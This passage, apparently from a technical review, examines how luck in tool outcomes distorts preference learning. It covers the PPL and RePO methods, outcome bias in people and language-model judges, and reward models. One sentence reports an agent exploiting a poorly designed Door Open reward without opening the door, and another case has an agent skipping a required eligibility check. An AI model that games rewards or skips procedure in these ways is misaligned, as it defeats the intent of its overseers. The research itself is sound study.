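Here s_l is the state l steps after the action, and γ is the discount factor. The expectation covers both μ's later actions and the environment's transitions, so the theorem holds when transitions are random. Cho and colleagues note that earlier versions of the result covered only single responses or token sequences with deterministic transitions.

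The refund task provides a check. With α at 1 and no discounting, the optimal policy hands over a failed refund 97 per cent of the time and ignores it 2.9 per cent of the time. The careless agent always ignores it, so its KL divergence from the optimal policy is −log 0.029, or 3.53. Calls to the fast tool fail 40 per cent of the time, so D is 0.4 × 3.53 = 1.41. Subtracting the action values directly gives the same answer, because the fast tool's value is 1.11 under the optimal policy, including the bonus, and −0.3 under the careless one.

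Substituting the theorem into the definition of regret gives

−regret = α log π_opt(a|s) − α · D(μ; s,a).

This expression doesn't require knowing the true rewards. Many reward functions make the same policy optimal, because one can add any amount to the reward for being in a state and subtract the expected amount for the next state. Such changes can change a segment's return but not its regret.

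### From the theorem to a training loss

As in DPO and CPL, the policy being trained, π, takes the place of π_opt. If μ⁺ produced the preferred segment and μ⁻ the other, PPL's preference probability is

P = σ( α Σ [ log π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − log π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) − D(μ⁺; sₜ⁺,aₜ⁺) + D(μ⁻; sₜ⁻,aₜ⁻) ] ).

The first two terms come from CPL. The other two move the trained policy towards the policy that generated the preferred segment and away from the policy that generated the rejected one.

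Calculating D exactly would mean running each behaviour policy again from every recorded step, which is expensive. Cho and colleagues therefore drop the discounting, look only L steps ahead, take an average instead of a sum, and treat the rest of the recorded segment as the one available sample of what the behaviour policy does next:

D(μ; sₜ,aₜ) ≈ (1/L) Σ log[ μ(aₜ₊ₗ|sₜ₊ₗ) / π(aₜ₊ₗ|sₜ₊ₗ) ], summed over l = 1, …, L

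With L = 0 there is no look-ahead, the extra terms vanish, and the loss is CPL's.

This approximation can reintroduce luck. Suppose π is already close to optimal and L is 1. If the fast tool worked in the careless agent's run, there was no failure to ignore, so the estimate of D for the first action is 0. If the tool failed, the estimate is 3.53. The exact value is 1.41 in both cases. Over many runs, the estimates average to the exact value, but their errors may not cancel in the loss, for the same reason that luck in returns doesn't cancel there.

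The approximation also limits how the policy record can affect training. The logarithm of μ/π equals log μ − log π. The log μ term stays fixed throughout training, and the log π term would be in the loss whatever μ was. The record therefore contributes one fixed number per pair, which changes how strongly the pair affects the policy but not which actions the pair makes more likely.

The log π part changes the loss even without a record. Each action's log-probability now appears once for its own step and again, divided by L, in the look-ahead of each of up to L earlier steps. Its weight therefore rises from 1 at the start of a segment to about 2 after L steps, whereas Shi and colleagues' DMPO gives earlier actions more weight. PPL could therefore differ from CPL in practice for reasons that have little to do with likelihood mismatch.

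In an appendix, Cho and colleagues write the loss with the full KL divergence at each later state instead of a single sampled action. In that form, the record does affect the direction of training, because it contains the probabilities of actions the behaviour policy could have taken but didn't.

### Results on simulated robot arms

The main experiments use the same six simulated robot-arm tasks as the CPL experiments, all from the MetaWorld collection. One dataset contained only runs from a policy that succeeded about half the time. A mixed dataset added runs from a policy that succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Each dataset had a dense version, which compared every pair of segments, and a sparse version, which had one comparison per segment.

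Cho and colleagues compared PPL with CPL and two other methods. One imitates the preferred segments, and the other, P-IQL, learns a reward function from the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks. Each underlying result is the best point on a training curve averaged over four random seeds.

| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
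|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| One policy, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Mixed, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL had the highest average in every row. Its largest lead over CPL was on the Bin Picking task with mixed, sparse data, where it succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time and CPL 18.0 per cent. But P-IQL beat PPL in 10 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, including all four for Door Open and three each for Plate Slide and Sweep Into. With sparse data from one policy, P-IQL reached 76.3 per cent on Plate Slide and PPL 64.0 per cent. On Door Open, PPL had the highest return but a fairly low success rate, which Cho and colleagues attribute to a poorly designed reward that an agent can exploit without opening the door. PPL has about 6 per cent of P-IQL's parameters.

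Most of PPL's lead over CPL is present even when one policy produced all the data. If likelihood mismatch explained the lead, the lead should depend heavily on mixing policies. With one policy, it averages 17 points for dense data and 21 for sparse data, compared with 23 and 26 when the data are mixed. On Bin Picking with sparse data from a single policy, PPL led by 87.2 to 26.5. The theory does predict some benefit with one policy if that policy is far from optimal, but CPL also averages lower than plain imitation in every row, which suggests that something about these datasets suited CPL badly.

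An appendix supports this suspicion. When Cho and colleagues trained both methods on the datasets from CPL's original experiments, PPL and CPL had almost equal averages, at 65 and 64 per cent with dense comparisons and 63 and 62 per cent with sparse ones. For their new datasets, they mixed policies, but they also kept the part of each run after the robot had succeeded, which CPL's data had cut off, and skipped a step that made the labels more accurate. PPL coped better with these last two changes, which is useful but isn't evidence that it separates skill from chance.

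As in CPL's own tests, a program labelled the data with regret estimates from a policy trained to succeed every time. These labels suit regret-based methods, but they may fit CPL's assumptions better than PPL's, because the estimates reflect what the expert would earn after each action, not what the weaker policy that produced the segment would earn. The labels then follow the optimal-advantage form, so the large gains can't show that behaviour-policy regret describes labellers more accurately.

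When no record of the behaviour policy exists, PPL can assume that the policy was certain to take each action it took. In one test, making this assumption instead of using a record lowered performance only slightly on data from one policy, but substantially on mixed data. This is the best evidence in the paper that a policy record helps when several policies contributed, although the test used only dense comparisons.

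Recording which policy produced a trajectory is easiest when the agent generates new data during training. Cho and colleagues also ran PPL this way on five of the tasks, comparing segments from the latest policy with segments from one of the previous 25. It did about as well as PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward function and has the advantage of unsupervised pretraining. The results were sensitive to the choice of segments to compare.

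Cho and colleagues don't describe adding randomness to the environment's transitions in any of their experiments, including those in the appendices. MetaWorld runs on the MuJoCo physics engine, whose simulations are deterministic unless the user turns on sensor noise, according to the *Simulation* page of its documentation. Cho and colleagues did add Gaussian noise while collecting runs, but they don't describe it as a change to the physics. If the noise altered the robot's actions before the program recorded them, as exploration noise usually does, the recorded action still determined the next state.

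The experiments can therefore test whether PPL handles data from different policies, but not whether it can distinguish those differences from real chance. The labels would also have been an obstacle, because Cho and colleagues followed the labelling procedure developed for CPL, which uses the deterministic formula for regret and so doesn't remove luck.

### RePO and language models

Kim and colleagues, a team that includes two of PPL's authors, adapted the method to language models and called it RePO. With a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, the first term becomes DPO's log-ratio:

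−regret = α log[ π_opt(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] − α · D(μ; s,a)

D is the same discounted sum as before. The practical version averages over all the remaining steps of the response instead of a fixed number L. A variant called RePO_det again assumes that the behaviour policy produced its output with probability 1, so it works with data from unknown models.

Part of the motivation is that chance affects outcomes. Kim and colleagues describe someone comparing two decisions, one of which happened to have a better outcome. The person may still prefer the other if it would have turned out well in most of the alternatives they can imagine.

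For chat, four Qwen models answered 16,000 prompts, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, scored the answers. Each pair contained the best answer and one of the other three, chosen at random. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference system, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 36.6 per cent of comparisons when trained with RePO, 34.7 per cent with KTO and 23.9 per cent with DPO, after a correction for length. KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, KTO beat RePO by 63.9 to 60.1 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and DPO scored 44.5.

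In the mathematics experiments, one model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five random seeds on GSM8K, the harder MATH set, and Minerva, whose problems are unlike the training data.

| Model size and test | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO_det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, GSM8K | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
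| 1.7 billion, MATH | 48.9 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| 1.7 billion, Minerva | 15.1 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| 4 billion, GSM8K | 87.7 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| 4 billion, MATH | 56.3 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
| 4 billion, Minerva | 24.6 | 26.8 | 21.7 | 21.4 |

RePO usually beat DPO, but KTO beat both versions of RePO in seven of the ten reported combinations of model and test. The comparison with DPO also isn't quite even, because in the mathematics experiments Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO and ended up giving it a learning rate ten times higher than the other methods had.

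The policy record made little difference in mathematics, where one model had written all the solutions. In chat, where four models had contributed, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.0 to 36.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 51.7 to 55.1 per cent for the larger one. This agrees with the robot-arm result that the record is more useful when the data come from several policies.

RePO's averaging also gives much more weight to the end of a response than to the start. If each token counts as a step, the log-probability of the last token in a 500-token solution has nearly eight times the weight of the first. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and trained the models to prefer the complete versions. The extra pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent for the smaller model but left RePO's almost unchanged, at 80.5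 before and 80.3 after. Kim and colleagues conclude that regret already contains the human tendency to judge unfinished work pessimistically. The weighting may also help to explain the result, because a loss that already puts most weight on the final tokens would probably gain little from extra training on endings.

These experiments don't test the claim about chance, because nothing outside the model adds to the text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that mismatch due to uncertain transitions "does not arise" in this setting. The mathematics data also use outcome labels, which record only whether the final answer was right, and DPO's assumptions already allow for such labels when transitions aren't random. Removing luck therefore doesn't explain why RePO did better than DPO here.

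An agent with tools would provide a real test, but recording which policy produced each run couldn't by itself correct labels based on outcomes. Suppose one careless agent produces two runs of the refund task, one with the reliable tool and one in which the fast tool happens to work. Both runs have the same policy record, and neither contains a failure for the agent to mishandle. A labeller who judges by results prefers the lucky run, and PPL and RePO would then make the agent more likely to choose the fast tool, as DPO does.

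## Whether human and AI labellers judge the decision or the outcome

People who label runs probably judge them partly by the decision and partly by the outcome. Psychologists have found that people rate a decision more highly when it turns out well, even if they know the exact odds the decision-maker faced, an effect called outcome bias. The evidence comes mostly from medical decisions and gambles, and only a few studies have examined how people or language models judge an agent's behaviour.

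### Outcome bias in people

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told students the odds and the result of several decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The physician knew the same odds in both versions, so the ending shouldn't affect the rating.

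In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a good outcome. For pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, students rated the success higher 44 per cent of the time and the failure higher 9 per cent of the time. They rated the two cases equally the rest of the time, partly because many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

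Students showed the bias even when they knew that outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students about this, and seven said they should ignore the outcome. Those seven still rated successes higher, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcome.

Another experiment used gambles settled by a roulette wheel, because readers might suspect that a physician knew more than the description reveals. Forty participants rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30. Choosing an 80 per cent chance of $300 over a certain $200 received an average rating of 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. Taking the $200 was also rated higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3). Similarly, when a labeller compares two refund runs side by side, a lucky result from the fast tool could make the reliable tool look like a worse choice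 than it was.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. On the same scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought that the outcome *should* count. Only 44 said that it probably or definitely shouldn't, and they also rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. The replication used a single scenario. It also had no version without an outcome, so it doesn't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists no other attempt to repeat the original study.

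These experiments measured ratings of single decisions, so we can't infer from them what share of preference labels luck would change. The refund task gives a rough idea. Suppose a labeller scores a run by the action value of the chosen tool plus a fraction w of the luck term. At w = 0 the labeller judges only the decision, and at w = 1 only the result. The reliable run scores 1 and the lucky fast run scores −0.3 + 1.8w. A noiseless labeller therefore prefers the lucky run only if w is above 0.72, so a moderate bias toward outcomes wouldn't change the label.

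When both runs used the fast tool and only one call worked, however, the noiseless labeller prefers the lucky run for any w above zero, even though the correct answer is a tie. If labellers have to choose a winner, luck therefore has the most influence on pairs in which the agent made the same decisions in both runs.

### Human labels for an agent's behaviour

Knox and colleagues tested the regret and return models on human labels from a simulated delivery task. A van moved around a ten-by-ten grid, earning $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and the grid also had coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. Participants learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. Knox and colleagues removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting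 a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The average loss on answers held back from fitting, where lower is better, was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57 per cent to the answer the person chose, compared with 54 per cent for the return model and 50 per cent for guessing. The regret model described the answers better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

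Knox and colleagues found that, among pairs of drives with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the drive that had improved the van's position more, which shows that they consider where an agent is heading. The study didn't test whether people discount luck, because its transitions were deterministic. The researchers suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the labelling screen can influence which they do.

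Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested that idea in the same kind of delivery task. In one experiment they showed people each drive's return or regret without telling them to use it. In others they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, or changed only the question. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows whether labels moved significantly towards the intended model.

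| Change | People per group | Towards return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in the same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes | No |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task may have tired people out. The untrained group's labels also already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

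All of those experiments used deterministic transitions. In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel was sensible when the van was far from its destination and unwise when it was close, but either choice could turn out well or badly. Ten people answered the question about decision-making, and their labels didn't move significantly towards regret and, on one measure, moved slightly away from it.

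Another ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This question was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, including any luck in getting there. Instead, it moved labels significantly towards regret. The wording may have made people imagine choosing a path before knowing the result, but the experiment didn't test this. With so few participants, it is hard to conclude more than that wording can matter and that its effect is difficult to predict.

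### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A labeller's judgement of a decision also depends on how they expect the agent to handle what comes next. Two labellers could agree about the fast refund tool's failure rate and still disagree about whether a particular agent should use it, because one expects the agent to recover from failures and the other doesn't.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people's beliefs about how well a simulated self-driving car drives affect their labels. They showed people 15 pairs of videos of the car. Each pair contrasted faster driving that left less room for error with more cautious driving, and all of the driving was legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Of 259 participants,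 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introduction. The analysis included only very high-confidence answers. Still, the introductory video did not change the clips that people compared, so at least some of them were considering what the car might do later, not just what it did on screen.

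Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the effect of wrong beliefs on training. They used Contrastive Preference Learning to train agents on a small grid with cliffs. Each agent took a random action with some fixed probability, and a program labelled the data using a probability that could be wrong. When the agent never acted at random, labels based on a 50% chance of random action reduced the average return from 7.92 to 3.47. When the agent did act at random half the time, labels based on perfect control gave an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for accurate labels.

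Accurate beliefs didn't always give the highest return. When the true probability was 10 per cent, labels that assumed perfect control gave a return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for labels based on accurate beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers examples of how the current agent behaves. They add that the examples need to be representative, because hiding the agent's failures would manipulate the labels.

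### How a chance failure affects a language model's advice

Language models now provide many of the judgements used to train agents, and they may also have an outcome bias. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured a related effect in agents that write lessons for themselves after each run. The study used 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that did the same job. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, the better one worked 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 per cent.

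Each trial began with a scripted run in which an agent chose a tool. The experimenter then assigned a success or a temporary failure, so the result was no evidence of whether the choice was good. A language model wrote a lesson from the run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It could see the full log, the previous result and one saved note, either the lesson or a comparison note.

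After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when they read an irrelevant note. The log and the reported failure were the same in both cases, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools. When models read the same lesson after a successful run, they chose the worse tool only 0.2 per cent of the time, so the lesson's effect also depended on the reported failure.

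In half of the tasks, failures were described in the log as independent one-off events. In these tasks, the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by 4.2 percentage points, after allowing for the small differences seen with the irrelevant note. This increase is a clear error. In the other half, where the log had no information on whether failures were independent, the increase was 18.1 points. Some of that may reflect reasonable caution, because a recent failure could mean that the tool was still broken.

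Nakayashiki tested 11 models, each through a single provider, and the results varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had been used, whether or not it had failed. The table shows the percentage of worse choices after a chance failure for the six models with the clearest effect. It also shows the percentages for two attempts to reduce the effect. The first added a note telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. The second used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change.

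| Model | Original instructions | Added note on decision quality | Same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
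| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |

Both changes helped on average, but neither made a clear difference for Mistral Large 4. All the failures in the study were temporary, so we don't know whether the new instructions would stop a model from learning that a tool was permanently broken.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models that read the resulting lesson chose that tool 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent with an irrelevant note. The original instructions may explain part of the difference between successes and failures. After a failure, they require the writer to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes that there was something to fix. In the example lessons that misled their readers, the writer recommended switching tools after an error, and the reader applied this advice to its first choice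 in a new run.

No model in this experiment compared two runs, so the percentages don't estimate how often an AI labeller would choose the wrong one. The small effect of lucky successes is also only weak evidence that a labeller wouldn't be misled by the lucky refund. The models had a log that clearly showed which tool was better, and both tools did the same job at the same cost. The fast refund tool, however, gives a better result than the reliable one whenever it works.

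A random result can change how a model writes about a decision, even when the model has the evidence to judge it properly, and this finding does carry over to labelling. Given the wide variation, a developer also can't assume that one AI labeller will behave like another. Prompting a labeller to say what went wrong in the losing run could lead to the same mistake as ReasoningBank's failure instructions, although Nakayashiki didn't test this.

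### What a judge misses when it sees only the ending

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that an AI judge asked whether the customer got a good result can tell little about the agent's decisions. Mohammadi tested judges on 400 runs of a simulated customer-service desk, whose written procedure requires the agent to check that an order is eligible before refunding it. Of these runs, 100 were correct and 300 were copies of correct runs with a single fault inserted. Some faults did not change the result, such as skipping the eligibility check before issuing a correct refund.

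A 14-billion-parameter model judged runs from only the customer's request and the final reply, so it could not detect the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the original, correct versions just as often. It tended to flag certain requests whether or not the run was faulty. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds.

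When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered as well as the information. In a later test, Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. It still caught every refund with a missing check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 cases where the agent had called the wrong tool.

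Checking the steps had weaknesses too. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four sentences to the agent's reply, each containing an invented promise. The step-checking judge caught one sentence all 8 times it appeared, but caught the promise only once in the 42 runs that used the other three. It also did less well on a real agent's mistakes, flagging 6 of the 13 faulty episodes that a rule checker found among 60.

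The simulated desk was deterministic, so these results concern poor procedure, not luck. An agent that skips the eligibility check and issues a correct refund has still assumed eligibility without confirming it. A judge that sees only the outcome can't distinguish this agent from a careful one, and it would also fail to distinguish an agent that made a lucky call to the fast tool. The experiment doesn't show whether the step-checking judge would blame an agent for a random timeout.

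### When a failure is evidence

Outcomes can sometimes be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, if the judge has no better source. Outcomes can also help people estimate unknown odds. For example, people can learn about an unfamiliar deck by drawing a few cards, but they learn nothing new from an ordinary deck if they replace the cards they draw. This evidence can improve later decisions, but it doesn't change how good the earlier one was.

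The same tool failure can therefore be bad luck for one decision and useful information for the next. Suppose one tool works 84 per cent of the time in normal conditions but always fails during an outage, and another works 60 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of tasks begin during an outage that lasts for the whole task, the first tool has about a 76 per cent chance of working on the first call, so it is the right choice for that call.

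If that call fails, the probability of an outage rises from 10 to 41 per cent, because outages cause a large share of failures. The chance that a second call will work falls to 50 per cent, so the agent should switch to the other tool. A labeller is therefore right to mark down a retry, but marking down the first call would be outcome bias. If only 2 per cent of tasks began during an outage, a second call would still have a 74 per cent chance of working, so a retry would be sensible.

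The luck term handles this correctly because it compares each outcome with what the agent could expect from its record so far. After the first failure, the record includes the error message, which changes the expected value of another call. A labeller needs to make the same adjustment, which is difficult without knowing whether this tool's failures tend to persist. The models faced much the same problem in Nakayashiki's tasks that included no statement about independence.

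Labelling an action for training also differs from deciding whether to blame the agent for it. Baron and Hershey wanted participants to judge a physician by what the physician knew at the time. By that standard, an agent that has never learned the fast refund tool's failure rate might be excused for using it. But the tool's action value is still −0.3, and training can teach the agent to avoid it. The labeller should therefore use the best available information about the odds. The labeller should ignore how a particular call turned out, because training can't teach the agent which calls will fail if nothing in its record predicts them.

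### Designing a labelling procedure

The most direct way to keep luck out of a label is to hide the outcome from the labeller. The labeller sees the record up to a decision and compares two possible actions before the environment responds. In a run with several decisions, the labeller is asked about each one separately, because the agent's next step often reveals what happened. For example, if the agent apologises and calls in staff, the labeller can tell that a refund failed. Mohammadi's results suggest hiding only the random result and leaving the agent's steps visible.

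Hiding results requires more labels and removes a way for labellers to discover that they are wrong. Someone who believes the fast tool almost never fails will keep choosing it if they never see a failure. They may also overlook harm they would have recognised if they had seen the result, such as a second refund caused by a misleading timeout message. Giving labellers the tool's measured failure rate helps with mistaken beliefs about how often it fails, provided the rate is accurate and applies to the case they are judging.

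Displaying the odds next to a visible outcome is unlikely to stop the outcome from influencing labellers. Baron and Hershey's participants knew the exact probabilities and still let the result affect their ratings. Displaying the calculated expected value or regret is a stronger intervention, and it clearly changed labels in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment, but someone must first assign a value to every outcome. If labellers then follow the displayed number, a program could produce the same labels, and the developer learns nothing about what people care about. A compromise is to show the possible results with their probabilities and let people decide how bad a double refund would be.

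Asking labellers which run reflects better decision-making is easy, but the evidence that it works is weak. Allowing ties is just as easy and gives labellers a correct answer when two runs contain the same decisions. However, ties don't rank one run above the other, so a dataset with many of them contains fewer useful comparisons for training.

Developers may also want to keep some outcome labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds. In their lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. For refunds, outcome labels would show how much people value a quick payment or dislike a double one, and decision labels would show which tool they would choose given the odds. This requires two sets of labels and a training method that keeps them separate, because pooling them would let luck affect the comparison of decisions again.

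A developer can measure how much luck affects the labels, whichever procedure they choose. Nakayashiki and Mohammadi both compared matched runs that differed in one controlled respect, and the same approach would work here. The developer takes a run, changes only the result of a random tool call, and asks separate labellers to rate the agent's decision in each version. If the labellers know the odds, any average difference in their ratings is outcome bias. Both versions have to end at the changed result, because a sensible agent would act differently after a failure, and its later choices would give labellers a legitimate reason to rate the runs differently.

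## Averaging over possible outcomes with reward models, values and repeated rollouts

Developers often have only outcome labels, which come from a program that checks how each run ended or from people who compare finished runs. These labels can still train an agent correctly if the training method averages over what the tools might have done before reinforcing any actions. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model does this. Developers can also correct each comparison for estimated luck, or run the agent many times from the same point and average the results.

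### Reward models and reinforcement learning

DPO gives a successful call to the fast refund tool and a failed one the same score, because the score includes only the agent's own actions. A reward model can take the whole trajectory as input, including the tool's reply, so it can give the two runs different rewards. With enough Bradley-Terry labels, it learns a reward of +0.5 for the successful call and −4 for the failed one, relative to the reliable run.

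Reinforcement learning then runs the agent in the environment, where the fast tool fails 40 per cent of the time. The average reward for choosing that tool is −1.3, which matches the true gap. Under the same KL penalty as before, the agent learns to use it 21 per cent of the time, which is optimal. An agent trained with DPO on the same labels uses it 38 per cent of the time. If the utilities are ten times larger, the fitted rewards are +5 and −40 and their average is −13, so the agent trained with reinforcement learning still chooses the reliable tool, whereas the DPO agent switches to the fast one. The labels were good enough in both cases, but DPO skips the step that averages over outcomes.

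A reward model can learn from one label per pair because it pools labels from similar runs, whereas Zhang and Ying's method needs many evaluators for each pair.

The reward model needs to see the observations. If a developer gives it only the agent's messages, it has to give every call to the fast tool the same reward, and the best fit is then a gap of −0.49, the same as DPO's. The reinforcement learning environment also needs realistic failure rates. A simulator in which the fast tool fails less than 11 per cent of the time would teach the agent to prefer that tool.

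### Conditions for learning the right policy

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that comparisons of whole trajectories can identify a reward function even if transitions are random. They assume that the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model based on total reward, and that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of known features. For a language model, these features could be the inputs to its last layer. With n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Random transitions don't interfere with fitting the reward because the labels depend on the states that occurred, which are included in the data.

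Accurate weights don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions and no transitions in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset. An action that rarely appears in the data can have a high estimated reward by chance. They address this with pessimism, judging each policy by the lowest value it could have under any reward function that fits the labels reasonably well. In a simulation of this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank as the data grew, but the loss from choosing the highest estimated reward didn't.

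For tasks with several steps, their guarantee for the pessimistic policy also requires known transition probabilities and data that cover the situations a good policy would reach. The probabilities are needed to calculate how often each policy visits each state. In the refund task, if the data contain no failed refunds, the reward model's estimate of how bad a failure is will only be a guess. A KL penalty helps somewhat by keeping the agent near behaviour that the data are more likely to cover.

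Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning algorithm interacts with the environment, so they don't need to know the transition probabilities. They place an interface between the algorithm and the labellers that keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the labels so far. When the algorithm queries the reward for a run, the interface checks whether these functions all give roughly the same reward, and returns that reward if they do. Otherwise, labellers compare the run with a fixed reference run several times, and the interface discards the reward functions that don't fit. The algorithm needs no more runs than it would with ordinary rewards, and the number of human comparisons depends on the complexity of the reward function, not on the number of runs.

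The guarantee assumes that the link function is known, and Wang and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A labeller prefers the best of three outcomes to the middle one 70 per cent of the time, the middle one to the worst 80 per cent of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3 per cent of the time. A logistic link fits these labels with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another link, which is straight near zero and flatter further out, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now consider a gamble with a 61 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 39 per cent chance of the worst. Compared with a certain middle outcome, it is worth −0.02 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the other. (The published example has the two probabilities the other way round, which makes the middle outcome better under both links.)

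If transitions were deterministic, the choice of link wouldn't matter, because both links rank the three outcomes in the same order. When an action can lead to several outcomes, the sizes of the gaps also matter, and they depend on the link. If a labeller is uniformly ten times as sharp, all the fitted rewards grow by the same factor, so the ranking of expected rewards doesn't change. Occasional random answers can change the ranking. Suppose labellers answer at random 10 per cent of the time, and the engineer fits a plain logistic model to the refund labels with the larger utilities. The successful fast run wins 94.4 per cent of its comparisons and the failed one loses 95 per cent, so the fitted rewards are +2.8 and −2.9 instead of +5 and −40. Their average is +0.5, and reinforcement learning chooses the wrong tool. Christiano and colleagues avoided this error by including random answers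 in their preference model.

### Exploring while the reward is uncertain

The agent may also need to explore to find out which outcomes are possible. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for exploring when transitions are random and unknown and the feedback consists of comparisons between whole trajectories. It estimates the reward function and the action values together, and favours combinations that fit the data and predict a high value. This leads the agent to try promising actions it has little data on. The number of runs needed grows with the cube of the task's length and the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error requires about four times as many runs.

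Fitting the reward function separately and then exploring with it can fail. Chen and colleagues describe how an inaccurate reward model can trap the agent in situations that provide no information about the mistake, so it may never find a good policy. This is a reason to collect fresh comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes instead of training for a long time against one fixed reward model.

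The same problem is much easier when transitions are deterministic. The reward of each step then equals the action value minus the value of the next state, as in the token-level derivation of DPO. Any guess at the action values therefore implies a total reward for every trajectory, which lets Chen and colleagues drop the separate reward function and one of their main assumptions.

They also show that labels for whole runs can be far less informative than rewards for individual steps. They construct a family of two-step tasks in which the transitions are known and the rewards depend on d numbers. The number of runs needed grows with d² when there is a reward after each step, but exponentially in d when only the total reward is given. This result concerns credit assignment in general, and averaging over the tools' random outcomes doesn't remove the difficulty.

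### When labels are almost always the same

A reward model can learn how large a difference is only if labels sometimes disagree. In the refund task with the larger utilities, the reliable run beats a failed fast run by 40. A Bradley-Terry labeller would prefer the failed run about four times in a billion billion comparisons, so any realistic dataset contains only preferences for the reliable run.

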